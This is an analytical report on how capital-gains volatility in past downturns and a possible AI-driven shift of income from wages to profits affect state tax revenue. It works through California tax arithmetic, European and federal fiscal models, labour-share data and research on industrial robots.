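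Massachusetts's flat tax rate gave it little protection because a small number of people still realised most of the capital gains. MassINC described the state budget as depending on when a handful of taxpayers chose to sell. The form of pay did make a difference. Massachusetts lost less than a third as much revenue from bonuses as from capital gains. Before the crash, California had collected well over half as much tax on options as on capital gains.

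Other states had similar trouble. The Rockefeller Institute's *State Fiscal Crisis Far Worse Than Economy Would Suggest* (2003) linked states' unusually deep budget problems to the collapse in capital gains, which most state income taxes cover. Nationally, long-term gains fell 57 percent between 2000 and 2002 and 74 percent between 2007 and 2009, according to the Department of the Treasury (2012). California's gains fell more both times.

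### 2008, when the whole economy shrank

The 2008 downturn was a broad recession, and capital gains accounted for a smaller share of the revenue loss. California's general fund tax revenue fell by $19.6 billion in 2008-09, about $5 billion of it because of lower revenue from taxes on capital gains. Corporation tax revenue fell by 20 percent, and sales tax revenue fell by 9 percent even though the state raised the rate by one percentage point in April 2009. The state had again entered the downturn with record spending, after general fund spending rose 7.5 percent to $103 billion in 2007-08, according to the Hoover Institution.

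A tax increase also contributed to the five-year recovery in the table. In 2012 California's voters approved Proposition 30, which added new top tax rates of up to 12.3 percent for high earners, starting with that year's income. Income tax revenue passed its old peak in 2012-13. A year before the vote, the state had expected that without such changes, revenue would not return to its 2007-08 level until 2013-14.

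### The postponed deadline of 2023

The 2022 downturn came without a recession. Revenue from California's three largest taxes had grown by 55 percent in the two years to 2021-22, and the state announced a record surplus of $97.5 billion, according to CalMatters (2025). Share prices then fell from January to October 2022. According to the State of California, the top 1 percent's income tax bills dropped by 40 percent that year while the state's economy was flat.

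Budget writers knew a fall was coming but expected it to be slower. In January 2023 Governor Gavin Newsom presented a chart that put capital gains at 9.7 percent of personal income in 2021 and projected a decline to 5 percent by 2025, according to CalMatters' *California's volatile tax system strikes again* (2023). Tax returns later put the 2021 figure at 11.6 percent and the 2022 figure at 5.2 percent, so gains had already fallen almost to the level the governor projected for 2025.

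In a normal year officials would have learned this in April, when high earners pay the tax they still owe for the previous year, in time for the governor's budget revision in May and the legislature's vote in June. But after severe storms that winter, the federal government gave taxpayers in 55 of California's 58 counties until October 2023 to file and pay, and later extended the date to November. California adopted the same dates for its own taxes. The delay covered final payments for 2022 and the quarterly payments for 2023 that high earners make on income without withholding.

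Suppose a state expects $30 billion in April and receives $12 billion. The other $18 billion will arrive in the autumn if taxpayers are just using an extended deadline, but perhaps only $8 billion will if their incomes have fallen. The state can't tell which is happening from its April receipts. California had to pass its 2023-24 budget without knowing how much of the missing money would come.

Withholding payments arrived on their normal schedule, but they gave little warning because most of the loss was in capital gains. Withholding fell by 1.2 percent in 2022, when capital gains fell by 55 percent, and rose by 1.8 percent in 2023. A budget office watching only payroll data would have seen a mild slowdown.

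When the payments arrived, revenue for 2022-23 was about $26 billion lower than the budget had assumed, and that budget year had ended months earlier. In December 2023 the Legislative Analyst's Office estimated a deficit of $68 billion, according to LAist's *California's budget is roughly balanced but growing deficits expected*, while the governor's budget the next month assumed a deficit of $38 billion. The postponed deadline didn't cause the loss, but it let the state commit to another year of spending before anyone could measure the loss, so the state had to make up the difference after the money was spent.

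Officials underestimated the fall in capital gains early in all three downturns, even when taxpayers filed on time. In January 2010 the finance department estimated gains of $42.4 billion for 2009, but the final figure was $28.8 billion. In January 2025 it estimated that gains had fallen about 8.5 percent in 2023, but complete tax returns later showed a 16 percent drop. The first estimate of gains after a crash is therefore probably too high.

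### What grew back

In all three downturns, California's income tax revenue fell sharply while most of the income in its economy remained. The figures below come from the state's *Summary of State Tax Collections*. The tax column covers all state taxes and compares the peak budget year with the next one.

| Downturn | Personal income per resident | State taxes per $100 of personal income |
|---|---|---|
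| Dot-com | $33,162 (2000) to $33,982 (2002) | $7.82 to $6.27 |
| 2008 | $42,714 (2007) to $41,530 (2009) | $7.16 to $5.98 |
| 2022 | $76,671 (2021) to $81,223 (2023) | $8.64 to $7.11 |

Personal income per resident rose through two of the downturns and fell by less than 3 percent in the other. By 2011 it was 6 percent above its 2007 level. But the state collected less tax on each $100 of income, because high earners' capital gains and stock pay, which had brought in so much tax, had shrunk. After the 2022 downturn, withholding grew by 9.5 percent in 2024 and 8.1 percent in 2025.

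Personal income is an imperfect measure of wages because it includes government benefits, which rise in recessions. Wages took longer than personal income to recover after 2008. In early 2010 the finance department estimated that wages had fallen 4.8 percent in 2009 and expected them to still be slightly below their 2008 level in 2011. Employers eventually hired again, and pay rose past its old peak.

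State taxes as a share of personal income look more like a case of erosion. They peaked at $7.82 per $100 in 2000-01 and did not return to that level for 20 years. But that peak depended on an exceptional bubble, and California then lost revenue in two ways that did not involve a loss of wages. It kept its vehicle tax cut, and a change in federal law ended its estate tax, which had brought in more than $900 million a year.

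The three downturns are therefore good evidence that a prolonged fall in share prices, whatever its cause, can cut a state's income tax revenue by a quarter for several years. They don't show how a lasting loss of wages would affect revenue, because wages recovered each time. They also resemble a future in which AI disappoints investors. If AI instead replaced many well-paid workers, profits and share prices might stay high, and the state could collect more tax on capital gains while the tax withheld from wages shrank every year. California did not experience that combination in any of these downturns.

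## Following a dollar that moves from wages to profits through a state's taxes

When a company uses AI to do an employee's work, it saves the employee's pay, and if nothing else changes, its profit rises by the same amount. Instead of taxing that pay, the state now has to tax the company when it reports the profit and the shareholders when they receive a dividend or sell their shares. At each stage, the state loses the ability to tax some of the money. The arithmetic here covers only what happens to a state's revenue if AI shifts income this way, not whether it has begun to do so on a large scale.

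### One hundred dollars of wages

In 2025, a California engineer filing as single with a taxable income of $200,000 owed the state $9.30 on the last $100 of salary. The California Franchise Tax Board's *2025 California Tax Rate Schedules* list a 9.3 percent rate on income between $72,724 and $371,479.

Now suppose AI takes over that part of the work and the $100 becomes profit. California taxes C corporations, companies that pay their own tax on profits, at 8.84 percent, according to the California Tax Service Center's *What is a C Corporation?*. Nearly all listed companies are C corporations. But California doesn't tax the whole $100 if the company sells in several states. Such a company divides its profit among those states by apportionment. California's formula counts only sales, and services are generally assigned to the state where the customer is, according to the California Franchise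 Tax Board's *2025 Instructions for Form 100 Corporation Tax Booklet*, so it doesn't matter where the staff work. If 12 percent of the company's sales are to Californians, the state taxes $12 of the $100 and collects $1.06.

The remaining $8.24 has to come from shareholders. The extra profit makes their shares more valuable, and California taxes gains and dividends at the same rates as wages. Its top rate is 13.3 percent, made up of 12.3 percent and an additional 1 percent on income above $1 million, which AICPA's *California* (2025), a guide from the accountants' professional body, calls the millionaire tax. At 13.3 percent, the state needs $62 of gains to collect $8.24. As a formula that works for any state:

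Share that must return = (tax rate on wages − company tax rate × share of sales in the state) ÷ tax rate on gains

For California this is (9.3 − 8.84 × 0.12) ÷ 13.3, or 0.62. So 62 percent of the original $100 must become taxed gains or dividends of California residents in the same year for the state to lose nothing. If those residents were in the 9.3 percent bracket, the figure would be 89 percent.

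The 62 percent figure is too low, because the company doesn't have the full $100 to pass on. It also owes federal corporate tax at 21 percent, which leaves about $78. Shareholders in California would have to realise $62 of that, or 79 percent.

The answer also depends on the worker. When a whole job disappears, the state loses tax on the entire salary, including the part it taxed at lower rates. The table uses the 2025 tax schedule for a single person and assumes that shareholders pay 13.3 percent.

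| Income that becomes profit | Tax lost per $100 | Share that must return as taxed gains |
|---|---|---|
| Whole job, taxable income of $50,000 | $3.07 | 15 percent |
| Whole job, taxable income of $150,000 | $6.93 | 44 percent |
| Part of a salary in the 9.3 percent bracket | $9.30 | 62 percent |
| Stock pay above $1 million | $13.30 | 92 percent |

A state could plausibly recover 15 percent from investors, but it is very unlikely to recover 92 percent. California would therefore lose far more tax revenue per dollar of pay if companies shrank senior engineers' stock awards than if they replaced call-centre staff.

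### Where the jobs and the customers are

The $1.06 figure applies if the job disappears only in California. If AI replaces workers across the country, California also collects tax on profit from jobs lost elsewhere, because a company in Ohio that sells to Californians owes California tax. Suppose companies turn $833 of wages into profit nationwide, and Californians lose $100 of those wages, or 12 percent. If Californians also make 12 percent of the purchases, the state taxes $100 of the new profit and collects $8.84. The gap shrinks to 46 cents, and gains equal to 3.5 percent of the lost wages would close it.

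The result depends a lot on whether AI hurts jobs in California more than jobs elsewhere. If Californians lost 20 percent of the wages but still made 12 percent of the purchases, the state would collect $5.30 for each $100 its residents lost, and 30 percent would have to return as gains. A small state with many well-paid jobs would do worse. Massachusetts, the most exposed state in Digital Planet's index, has about 2 percent of the country's population and so probably a similar share of most companies' customers. A state with many customers and few software firms or banks could gain revenue.

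The 12 percent is an assumption, roughly equal to California's share of the American population. A company that makes half its sales abroad might make only 6 percent of them in California, which would cut the state's $1.06 to 53 cents.

The company may also owe less than 8.84 percent. For 2024 to 2026, California has capped the tax credits a company can use at $5 million a year and suspended the deduction for past losses for all but smaller companies. Once these limits end, for tax years that start in 2027, a profitable AI company with years of accumulated losses and research credits could pay little on the extra profit. Companies that gave up credits under the cap can also choose to receive them later as refunds, so part of the corporation tax that California is collecting now will be offset by lower collections in future years.

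The example treats AI as free, but a company that saves $100 of wages might spend $40 on AI services. Its profit rises by $60, and the $40 goes to the AI developer. Some of that money pays engineers in California, which taxes wages at up to 13.3 percent, and some pays for chips and electricity from elsewhere.

Not every displaced worker stops earning. ITIF, a Washington technology think tank, argues in *AI Is Not Going to Reduce Labor's Share of Income* (2026) that the tax base would shrink only if the labour share fell dramatically and for many years, which it considers highly unlikely because displaced workers tend to find other jobs. In the example, a new job can make up the state's loss if it pays nearly as much as the old one. If the engineer finds work at 89 percent of the old pay, the tax on the new wages plus the $1.06 from the company replaces the lost $9.30, and the state needs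 no gains. At 70 percent, the state recovers $6.51 from wages and $1.06 from the company, leaving it $1.73 short.

The extra profit also might not last, because competitors can buy the same AI and cut their prices, passing the saving to customers. RAND's *Federal Revenue When AI Replaces Labor*, which simulated AI displacing 10 percent of the workforce, warns that if AI is widely available at cost, falling prices and profits could reduce federal tax revenue further. California would collect sales tax on the saving only if customers spent it on taxable items.

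The result reverses for partnerships and S corporations. Their profits pass to the owners, who owe personal income tax on them whether or not the firm pays the money out, as the California Budget & Policy Center's *A Graduated Corporate Tax* explains. If a California law firm replaces $100 of junior lawyers' pay with AI and its partners earn over $1 million, the state's tax on that money rises from $9.30 to $13.30.

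### How gains leave the state's reach

For a large listed company, then, most of the recovery depends on shareholders, and four things stand between their gains and the state.

The simplest way to keep the dollar from being taxed right away is to defer the tax. An owner who needs cash can borrow against shares instead of selling them, and companies can add to the delay by reinvesting their profits rather than paying dividends. Brookings' *Future Tax Policy* describes an extreme hypothetical case in which AI systems run AI companies, reinvest most of the surplus in data centres and power plants, and leave little taxable profit.

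Deferral alone doesn't necessarily cost a state much in the long run. If the reinvested profit earns a normal return, the gain grows, and so does the tax due when the owner sells. But California has to pay its teachers this year, and it may not collect that tax until 2040.

The second leak makes many deferrals permanent. When an investor dies, tax law resets the starting value of the shares to their price on that day. The investor from the first section, who has an unrealised gain of $40,000, would owe up to $5,320 in California tax if they sold the shares. If the investor dies and the heirs sell at the same price, the heirs owe no tax on that gain. California once recovered some of this lost revenue through its estate tax, but it no longer has one.

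Third, many owners live elsewhere. A state generally taxes gains on shares only if the seller lives there, so California collects nothing when a New Yorker or a Norwegian fund sells shares in a San Jose company. California also collects nothing when a founder moves from Palo Alto to Nevada before selling, even if the shares gained all their value before the move.

The fourth leak is through pension funds and other accounts that owe no tax on gains. Workers pay income tax on withdrawals from most retirement accounts, but often decades later, and federal law bars a state from taxing the pensions of people who have moved away. Higher share prices partly offset the state's loss by reducing what it has to contribute to its own employees' pension funds.

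The last two leaks are large. In *Who's Left to Tax?*, Rosenthal and Mucciolo (2024) used the Federal Reserve's financial accounts to estimate that the share of American stock held in taxable accounts fell from 79 percent in 1965 to 27 percent in 2022. Foreign investors, retirement accounts and other tax-exempt holders now own most of the rest.

Of the $78 the company has left after tax, about $21, or 27 percent, belongs to taxable accounts. Even if Californians owned all of those accounts and realised the whole gain at once, the state would collect $2.81 from them. Adding the company's $1.06 brings the total to $3.87, against $9.30 before, so no share of these accounts would be enough to make up the loss in this calculation. If Californians owned 12 percent of the taxable accounts, the total would be $1.40. Their true share is probably higher, especially in technology companies whose founders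 and staff live in the state.

Share prices offer one important way around that limit because they depend on profits expected for years ahead. If investors expect the extra $100 to recur every year and value the company at 20 times its after-tax profit, the shares gain about $1,560 at once. If Californians with taxable accounts own a tenth of the shares and sell them, the state collects about $21, enough to cover the yearly gap of $8.24 for two and a half years. After that, the gap continues, but the state has already taxed the one-time gain.

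A state can therefore collect tax on a shift of income to capital before it loses tax on wages. Something like this may be happening in California now, where tax revenue from capital gains and stock pay is surging while payrolls hold up. If investors are right about AI, part of that revenue is tax collected early on profits that companies will make later, partly by employing fewer people. If investors are wrong, share prices will fall and tax revenue will fall with them, as in 2001 and 2022.

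### A Swedish municipality

Swedish municipalities and regions charge a flat tax on earned income, which includes wages, pensions and self-employment income, at a combined rate that averages about 32 percent. Only the national government taxes capital gains, dividends and company profits, so income that moves from wages to profits is no longer subject to local income tax.

When 100 kronor of wages becomes profit, the local tax falls from about 32 kronor to nothing, however much of the profit local people receive. Retired residents give municipalities some protection, since AI can't displace pension income. Municipalities also receive national grants, so the national government could pass on some of the tax it collects from capital, but only if it chose to.

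In return, a stock market crash barely affects a Swedish municipality's tax revenue. A state that taxes only wages risks State B's slow revenue loss. Taxing investment gains heavily reduces that risk but exposes the state to swings like State A's. Ohio's cities are closer to the Swedish case than California is, since they tax wages and business profits but not investment gains.

### Larger swings

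How much a growing reliance on gains adds to those swings follows from a standard formula for the variance of a sum. Call wages' share of revenue w and gains' share g. Let a be the typical yearly swing in tax from wages, b the swing in tax from gains, and r the correlation between them, which is 1 if they always move together and 0 if they are unrelated. Then:

(overall swing)² = (w × a)² + (g × b)² + 2 × r × (w × a) × (g × b)

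A swing here means the same as in Pew's volatility score. Suppose tax from wages swings by 3 percent, tax from gains by 30 percent, and the correlation between the two is 0.5.

| | Gains are 15 percent of revenue | Gains are 30 percent of revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Wages: w × a | 0.85 × 3 = 2.55 | 0.70 × 3 = 2.1 |
| Gains: g × b | 0.15 × 30 = 4.5 | 0.30 × 30 = 9 |
| Wages squared | 6.50 | 4.41 |
| Gains squared | 20.25 | 81.00 |
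| Moving together | 11.48 | 18.90 |
| Sum | 38.23 | 104.31 |
| Overall swing (square root) | 6.2 percent | 10.2 percent |

Doubling the share of revenue that comes from capital gains, from 15 to 30 percent, raises the typical swing in revenue by about two thirds. For a state with $200 billion in revenue, a typical bad year would cost about $20 billion rather than $12 billion. Gains account for most of the variance even at the 15 percent share, so a perfectly steady wage tax would lower the swing there only from 6.2 to 4.5 percent of revenue.

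The correlation between wages and gains matters less than the share of gains. If wages and gains were unrelated, the two swings would be 5.2 and 9.2 percent, and if they always moved together, 7.1 and 11.1 percent. In past recessions both fell at once. AI could weaken that link, or reverse it in years when companies cut staff and their share prices rise. With a correlation of −0.5, the swings would fall to 3.9 and 8.2 percent, though a state's wage tax could still be shrinking.

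These numbers are modest for California, whose 15-year volatility score is above 14. Even if capital gains and stock pay together made up 30 percent of revenue, they would have to swing by about 44 percent a year to produce a score of 14.5. The calculation groups stock pay with gains because it follows share prices.

The formula doesn't show the level of revenue, and gains can reach 30 percent of the total either because they rise or because wages fall. A state might collect 100 in revenue, 85 from wages and 15 from gains. If revenue from gains rises to 36 and revenue from wages stays at 85, the state collects 121, and after a typical 10 percent fall it still has more than 100. If revenue from wages falls to 35 and revenue from gains stays at 15, it collects 50. The overall swing is 10.2 percent in both cases.

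### A model of European budgets

The $100 example holds everything else in the economy still, and AI would presumably make the economy grow. Bastani, Graetz and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure*, modelled the combined effect for the European Union, where governments tax labour more heavily than capital and pay for most health care and education. They start from an equation for the government's deficit before interest, with everything measured as a share of value added, which is the economy's output before consumption taxes:

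Deficit = S − aL − b(1 − L) − c(1 − S) − X

| Symbol | Meaning | EU value, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| S | Spending on public services | 18.3 percent |
| L | Labour share | 51.9 percent |
| a | Tax rate on labour income | 37.0 percent |
| b | Tax rate on capital income | 19.6 percent |
| c | Tax rate on private consumption | 19.6 percent |
| X | Other taxes, minus cash benefits and other spending | Held constant |

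If labour's share of income falls by one point, the government loses 0.37 points of labour tax and gains 0.196 points of capital tax, so the deficit rises by 0.174 points. If spending on public services rises by one point, the deficit rises by 1.196 points, because the government spends the extra point and also loses 0.196 points of tax on the private consumption those services replace.

In the main scenario, capital takes over a further 5 percent of tasks in the private sector and 2.5 percent in public services. Each of these tasks initially costs 20 percent less than when a worker did it. The labour share falls by about 4.5 points, and each point of that fall adds 0.174 points to the deficit, for a total of 0.79 points. Earlier research found a similar fall in the labour share, about 5 points, in companies worldwide between 1975 and 2012.

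Public services add another 0.09 points to the deficit. Wages rise by 2.8 percent across the economy, and hospitals and schools have to match that increase even though they automate fewer tasks, so their services become more expensive relative to other goods. In total, the deficit rises by 0.87 points of value added. Output grows by 12.3 percent, and tax receipts grow too, but more slowly.

That result assumes that people want more health care and education as they grow richer and that governments provide it. In a second version, governments provide the same quantity of services as before. Output grows by 14 percent, spending on services falls by about 2 points as a share of the economy, and the deficit falls by 1.54 points. The labour share falls in both versions, so the deficit rises in one and falls in the other only because of what governments do with services. Services could grow by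 7.3 percent without worsening the deficit, but people would want them to grow by 11.3 percent.

Automating public services faster makes the deficit slightly larger. When services automate as many tasks as the private sector, the deficit rises by 0.92 points rather than 0.87, because the savings on services are smaller than the tax revenue lost as more income moves to lightly taxed capital.

Bastani and Waldenström argued in *AI, Automation and Taxation* (2024) that faster growth could let governments spend more on services without raising tax rates. In the newer model, this holds only if services grow more slowly than people want.

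The size of the effect depends heavily on the gap between a country's tax rates on labour and capital. The deficit rises by 1.43 points in Slovakia, 0.41 in Luxembourg and 1.10 in Sweden, which taxes labour at 37.5 percent and capital at 14.9 percent. A Swedish municipality would face a harder problem because its own tax rate on capital is zero.

Changing the model's assumptions could move the total in either direction. The model assumes everyone stays employed, so it leaves out lost wages and extra unemployment benefits. It also assumes that pensions and other cash benefits grow as fast as the economy. If they grew only as fast as wages, their share of the economy would fall by 1.5 percentage points, which would more than offset the increase in the deficit.

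For an American state, the most important assumption is who owns the capital. When foreign investors finance all the capital that automation adds, and each country taxes only its own residents' capital income, the deficit rises by 2.9 points even if services don't grow. When countries tax capital income where companies use the capital, the deficit rises by between 0.2 and 0.8 points. A state's income tax resembles the first case because it reaches only residents' gains, while its corporation tax is closer to the second because it is based on sales in the state, wherever the owners live.

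### What federal estimates imply for states

The Budget Lab at Yale has made similar estimates for the American federal government, in work by John Iselin and Ryan Nunn that TaxProf Blog summarises in *How Potential AI Futures Would Play Out in the Current Tax System*. If AI brought rapid growth, federal revenue in 2030 would be up to $216 billion (3.3 percent) higher than the Congressional Budget Office forecasts. The gain would be roughly twice as large if labour and capital kept their 2026 shares of income, so the shift to capital cancels about half of the revenue that growth would otherwise add.

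Axios' *Don't count on AI to fix America's deficit problem* (2026) defines rapid growth as 3.3 percent a year. With slow growth from AI, federal revenue hardly changes. Even with rapid growth, the gain is about a tenth of the $2.2 trillion deficit forecast for 2030.

When income moves from wages to profits, the federal government loses a smaller share of its tax than California does. The top federal rate is 37 percent on wages, 21 percent on company profits and 23.8 percent on long-term gains. Leaving payroll taxes aside, $100 of a top earner's wages brings in $37 of federal tax, and the same $100 as profit brings in $21 immediately, or 57 percent as much. California collects $1.06 on the profit, which is 11 percent of the $9.30 it collects on the wages. Federal tax also doesn't depend on which state the shareholders live in or move to.

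A state that loses more than its share of well-paid jobs is therefore likely to do worse than the federal government. Suppose growth alone would raise a state's revenue by 6.6 percent, about the federal figure without the shift. If the shift cost the state twice as large a share of its revenue as it costs Washington, the loss would cancel the gain. If job losses were spread evenly across the country, California would do better than the federal government, because it would collect $8.84 of company tax for each $9.30 it lost. Yale's estimates don't show which case applies, because they treat the country as a whole.

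Inequality among workers would also change the result. Iselin and Nunn note that if AI widened the gap between high and low wages, revenue would rise, because high earners pay higher rates. This effect would be stronger in California than in a state with a flat tax. But in RAND's simulation, losing high-income jobs would cost the federal government a disproportionate amount of revenue, and higher profits would not make up the difference unless corporate tax rates rose significantly.

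Growth alone does little to raise revenue as a share of gross domestic product (GDP). Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner (2026), in *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?*, estimate that if productivity grew half a percentage point faster each year and everyone's income rose in proportion, federal debt after 30 years would be 39 percentage points of GDP lower. Higher revenue relative to GDP accounts for only 2 of those points. About 30 come from spending growing more slowly than the economy, partly because Social Security payments to existing retirees rise with prices, not wages.

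States have less spending of that kind. Schools, universities and prisons spend most of their money on staff, and a state that let teachers' pay fall far behind other pay would soon have trouble hiring them. A state would get much of the relief that growth offers the federal government only if it let its services shrink relative to the economy, which is the choice behind the two European results.

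The nearest historical evidence comes from industrial robots. *Industrial automation and local public goods* finds that revenue and spending per person fell significantly in American state and local governments more exposed to automation, compared with those less exposed. The spending cuts fell mainly on schools, mostly because state support declined, and test scores dropped. Robots lowered employment and wages in particular industries and regions, so this is good evidence that the profits from automation don't automatically return to the governments whose workers lost out. It is weaker evidence about California, where AI threatens a different group of workers and many of the technology's owners still live and pay tax.

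## Checking whether AI is shifting income away from wages

Workers now receive a smaller share of American income than at any time on record. But total pay is still growing, and the evidence that AI caused the share to fall is weak. Analysts can check whether AI has begun to shift income away from wages by tracking the national labour share, jobs and pay in occupations that AI could take over, unemployment among recent graduates, technology jobs in California, and companies' reports of how AI is affecting their staffing.

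### The national labour share

Workers at businesses outside farming received 52.7 percent of those businesses' output in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest share since the series began in 1947, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' quarterly release *Productivity and Costs* (2026). The previous low was 52.8 percent in the second quarter, according to the bureau's *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026*.

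The Commerce Department's measure covers the whole economy, including government. By that measure, pay and benefits were 49.6 percent of gross domestic income in the same quarter, according to Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026). This year is on course to be the only one since 1929 in which workers received less than half. A third measure, which ITIF uses, was 57 percent in 2023. An analyst has to use one series throughout, because comparing ITIF's 57 percent with the Bureau's 52.7 percent would mix two definitions and could exaggerate the fall.

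The labour share falls when output per hour grows faster than real pay per hour. Over the year to the third quarter, output per hour rose 2.4 percent and hourly pay rose 0.7 percent after inflation. If the prices businesses charge rose as fast as consumer prices, the difference lowered the labour share by about 0.9 percentage points.

Pay can rise even as its share of income falls. Before inflation, hourly pay rose 4.2 percent over the year and hours worked rose 0.2 percent, so total pay grew by about 4.4 percent. Over the same period, companies outside finance increased their profit per unit of output by 18.7 percent. So far, both the wage and capital parts of the national tax base have grown, but capital's share has risen.

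AI could raise capital's share of income without replacing any workers, because chipmakers and cloud companies can earn large profits from selling AI equipment and services. The sums are large. The New York City Comptroller's *AI and New York City's Fiscal Future* (2026) cites a Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis estimate that AI investment accounted for nearly 40 percent of real economic growth in the first three quarters of 2025. These profits add to a state's revenue without reducing wages, but they make that revenue more dependent on share prices.

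The timing also suggests that AI is not the only cause. By ITIF's measure, the labour share ranged from 57 to 64 percent between the 1950s and 2023, and it was already at the bottom of that range when few companies used AI.

One percentage point of labour share equals about 1.9 percent of wages. Withholding brings in about 43 percent of California's general fund, or roughly $100 billion a year, so a 1.9 percent fall in Californians' wages would cost the state about $1.9 billion a year, before counting any extra tax on capital. Revenue from taxing capital gains can fall by several times that amount in one bad year.

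Estimates for a single quarter are also unreliable. The Bureau first estimated third-quarter productivity growth at an annual rate of 3.6 percent, then raised it to 4.9 percent. It also cut its estimate of second-quarter hourly pay growth by one percentage point.

### Jobs and pay in exposed occupations

From 1975 to 2019, companies usually hired heavily and laid off few people in booms, and did the reverse in slumps. Over the past couple of years, both nationally and in New York City, they have hired little and also laid off few. The New York City Comptroller suggests that AI may be replacing entry-level work first. Hiring and layoffs would also both be low if companies had hired too many people in 2021 and 2022 and were now shrinking by not replacing everyone who leaves.

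AI use is highest in finance, information and professional services, so job losses from AI should appear there first. Productivity in the more exposed industries rose in 2025, but Morgan Stanley, whose estimate the Comptroller cites, attributed the rise to higher output and found little evidence that companies were replacing workers. A law firm shrinks the wage tax base if it handles the same cases with fewer staff, but not if it handles more cases with the same staff.

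The newest national figures fit the first case better. Hours worked were flat in the third quarter of 2026 while output grew at an annual rate of 4.9 percent. Manufacturing productivity fell 0.1 percent over the year, so the productivity gains came from the rest of the economy, where most AI-exposed work is. This is consistent with an effect from AI, but output per hour also rises when companies limit hiring for other reasons while their sales grow.

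A total can stay flat while the kind of work people do changes. Chief financial officers report that routine clerical work is shrinking while skilled technical jobs grow. Suppose a California company replaces three clerks, who each have a taxable income of $50,000, with one engineer who has a taxable income of $150,000. The wage bill stays the same, but there are two fewer jobs. An analyst who counts only jobs would expect revenue to fall, but the state's income tax rises from about $4,600 to about $10,400.

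Manhattan office leasing is another sign of what employers expect. Companies leased nearly 31 million square feet in 2025, 32.3 percent more than the year before, and leasing sped up again in early 2026. Office leases often run for ten years or more, and a company that expected to halve its staff would be unlikely to sign one. Some of the new tenants are AI companies, however, so the leases are weaker evidence about banks and law firms than the total suggests.

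### Recent graduates

Young adults with a college degree normally have a much lower unemployment rate than those without one. In the 12 months to March 2026, the graduates' rate was higher for the first time on record, at 7.3 percent compared with 7.1 percent, according to the New York City Comptroller. The reversal matters more than the 0.2-point gap, which means little by itself in a household survey. Only part of the reversal comes from graduates doing worse, because unemployment among young people without degrees had fallen substantially over the previous two years.

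A bad job market for graduates would barely reduce current revenue, since people in their first jobs pay little income tax. A state's high earners at 45 mostly found a good first job at 23, so if AI closed off many of those jobs, the loss of revenue could take a decade or two to appear. But those graduates might find other routes into well-paid work, as earlier cohorts did after recessions.

### California's technology jobs

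CalMatters reported that Bay Area employment fell 1.3 percent in the information industry and 1.5 percent in professional and business services between September 2024 and August 2025. A research group attached to the California Business Roundtable, an employers' association, counted more than 130,000 high-tech jobs lost in the state up to early 2025, including manufacturing jobs. California's unemployment rate reached 5.6 percent in September 2025, the highest of any state.

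Jeff Bellisario, who runs the Bay Area Council Economic Institute, pointed out that earlier technology booms had brought employment booms, but told CalMatters that "AI is not a job-gainer." The absence of new jobs is weaker evidence of AI's effect than it may seem, because much of the job loss came before early 2025, when companies used AI for a narrow range of tasks, and because technology companies had hired more heavily than most during the pandemic.

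Tax revenue rose as jobs fell, helped by growing stock pay at the largest technology companies. Income tax revenue can keep growing while the workforce shrinks if the remaining workers are paid more and share prices hold.

### Companies' own reports

Some companies cite AI when they announce layoffs, as Salesforce did when it cut thousands of jobs. These statements are poor evidence because investors are likely to look more favorably on an executive who credits new technology than on one who admits to hiring too many people.

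Surveys are better evidence than company announcements because they also reach companies that make none. The New York City Comptroller reports the results of a Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta survey of about 750 chief financial officers. Over half of the companies had invested in AI by early 2026, mostly to make production more efficient and not to reduce labour costs. Of the companies using AI, 57 percent used it in three or fewer business functions. The effect on total employment through 2026 was under 0.4 percent. Large companies expected to cut jobs, and smaller ones expected to add some.

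By a rough calculation, the labour share would fall by about 0.2 percentage points if 0.4 percent of jobs disappeared, each at average pay, and output stayed the same. That is less than a quarter of the past year's estimated fall of 0.9 points. AI could account for more of the fall if it raises workers' productivity faster than their pay, or through the profits of the companies that sell it.

Estimates of how many companies use AI also depend on the data source. A Census Bureau survey found that about 18 percent of American workplaces, employing 32 percent of workers, used it in late 2025 and early 2026. In April, the survey's figure was 16.8 percent for New York State and 19.8 percent for the country. But the state accounts for about 9 percent of national use of Claude, Anthropic's AI model, and about 6 percent of the country's jobs. Employees may be using AI before their employers report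 it.

### What else could move the signals

The table sets out how three causes unrelated to AI could move each signal in the same direction.

| Signal | High interest rates | Over-hiring in 2021 and 2022 | Business cycle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labour share | Slow hiring holds down pay while sales continue | Companies grow into the staff they already have | Profits rise faster than pay in a boom |
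| Jobs in exposed occupations | Banks and software companies cut back when borrowing is expensive | Staffing returns to its earlier trend | Companies postpone hiring |
| Graduate unemployment | Companies stop recruiting before they lay anyone off | Junior posts are already full | New entrants suffer first in any slowdown |
| California technology jobs | Start-ups lose cheap funding | The same companies hired most in the pandemic | Advertisers and business customers spend less |
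| Companies' reports | Executives credit AI for cuts that save money on debt | Executives credit AI for cuts that reverse a mistake | Executives credit AI for cuts that follow weak sales |

Comparing occupations within one industry and one city removes much of this noise. High interest rates put pressure on a bank's whole payroll, whereas AI should cut document reviewer jobs faster than branch manager jobs. The effect of over-hiring should also wear off once staffing returns to trend, so if occupations exposed to AI were still shrinking faster than others at the end of 2027, the hiring spree of 2021 would be a poor explanation.

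For a budget office, the clearest warning would be a fall in ordinary wage withholding in a year when company profits and total output were rising, because a recession would reduce all three. California has not yet seen withholding fall while profits and output rose.

### Industrial robots and American public budgets

Factory robots are the closest historical test. They took over work in particular industries and places long enough ago for economists to trace the effects on public budgets.

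Research of this kind usually measures a place's exposure to robots based on which industries employed its workers before robots spread and how many robots each industry later installed across the country or abroad. If carmakers employ 20 percent of a county's workers and add 10 robots per thousand workers nationally, while the county's other industries add none, the county's exposure is 2 robots per thousand workers. Economists prefer this to counting the robots in the county itself, because a county might have few robots only because its factories were already failing. Conditions in one county don't determine how fast carmakers automate everywhere, so the exposure measure largely avoids this problem.

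Spreen, Wang and Yang (2025) found in *Industrial automation and local public goods* that governments more exposed to automation lost revenue per person, and that they cut school spending mainly because state support fell. The fall in state support is a little surprising, because many states design their school funding to send more money to districts with weak tax bases. One plausible reason is that exposed counties cluster in the same states, so those states were losing revenue at the same time as their districts and were much less able to help than if only one town had been struggling.

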